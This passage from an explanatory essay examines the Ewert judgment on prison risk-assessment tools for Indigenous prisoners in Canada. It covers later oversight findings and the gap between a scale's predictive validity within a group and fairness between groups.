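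Neither invented county would automatically break such a rule, because each has outcome rates for both groups. A county that had never collected the rates for one group, despite credible doubts about the tool, would probably break it, whatever its label shares. Skeem and Lowenkamp's study of the PCRA would not meet the standard for Native Americans, because it left them out.

Ewert won his claim under the statute because the service had not done the research, but the lack of research also caused his constitutional claims to fail. The Supreme Court of Canada found a risk that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but no evidence that they overestimated those prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. He needed that evidence for his equality claim. The judges also noted that an inaccurate tool could underestimate risk and endanger the public.

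The majority wrote that officials must stop assuming that treating all offenders the same way is enough to treat them fairly. Under the judgment, a Canadian prison service could therefore have to use a score differently for Indigenous prisoners, which would invite strict scrutiny in the United States.

The declaration did not overturn any past decision about Ewert or anyone else. According to Indigenous Watchdog, a website that tracks Canada's commitments to Indigenous peoples, the correctional investigator, the federal prison ombudsman, later recommended that in 2019–20 the service respond publicly to the judgment and hire outside experts to test all the risk tools it used with Indigenous prisoners. Six years after the judgment, the Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) found that the disparities had persisted and in some cases grown. Indigenous people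 made up a third of federal prisoners, were overrepresented at higher security levels and served more of their sentences behind bars.

The Correctional Service of Canada has since published research, but mostly on the Custody Rating Scale, which was not one of the five tools in Ewert's case. Staff use the scale to help set a prisoner's first security level. In new studies described in the *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025), researchers tested it separately on Indigenous men and women, with advice from outside academics, and concluded that it had predictive validity for every group. The service was also developing guidance to help staff consider Indigenous prisoners' social history and strengths when they set security levels.

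Predictive validity usually means that people with higher scores have worse outcomes more often. A scale can be valid in this sense within each group and still give Indigenous prisoners higher scores than other prisoners who pose the same risk. Ewert had complained about this possibility. Ruling it out would require comparing the outcomes of Indigenous and other prisoners with the same score, and the overview does not report that comparison.
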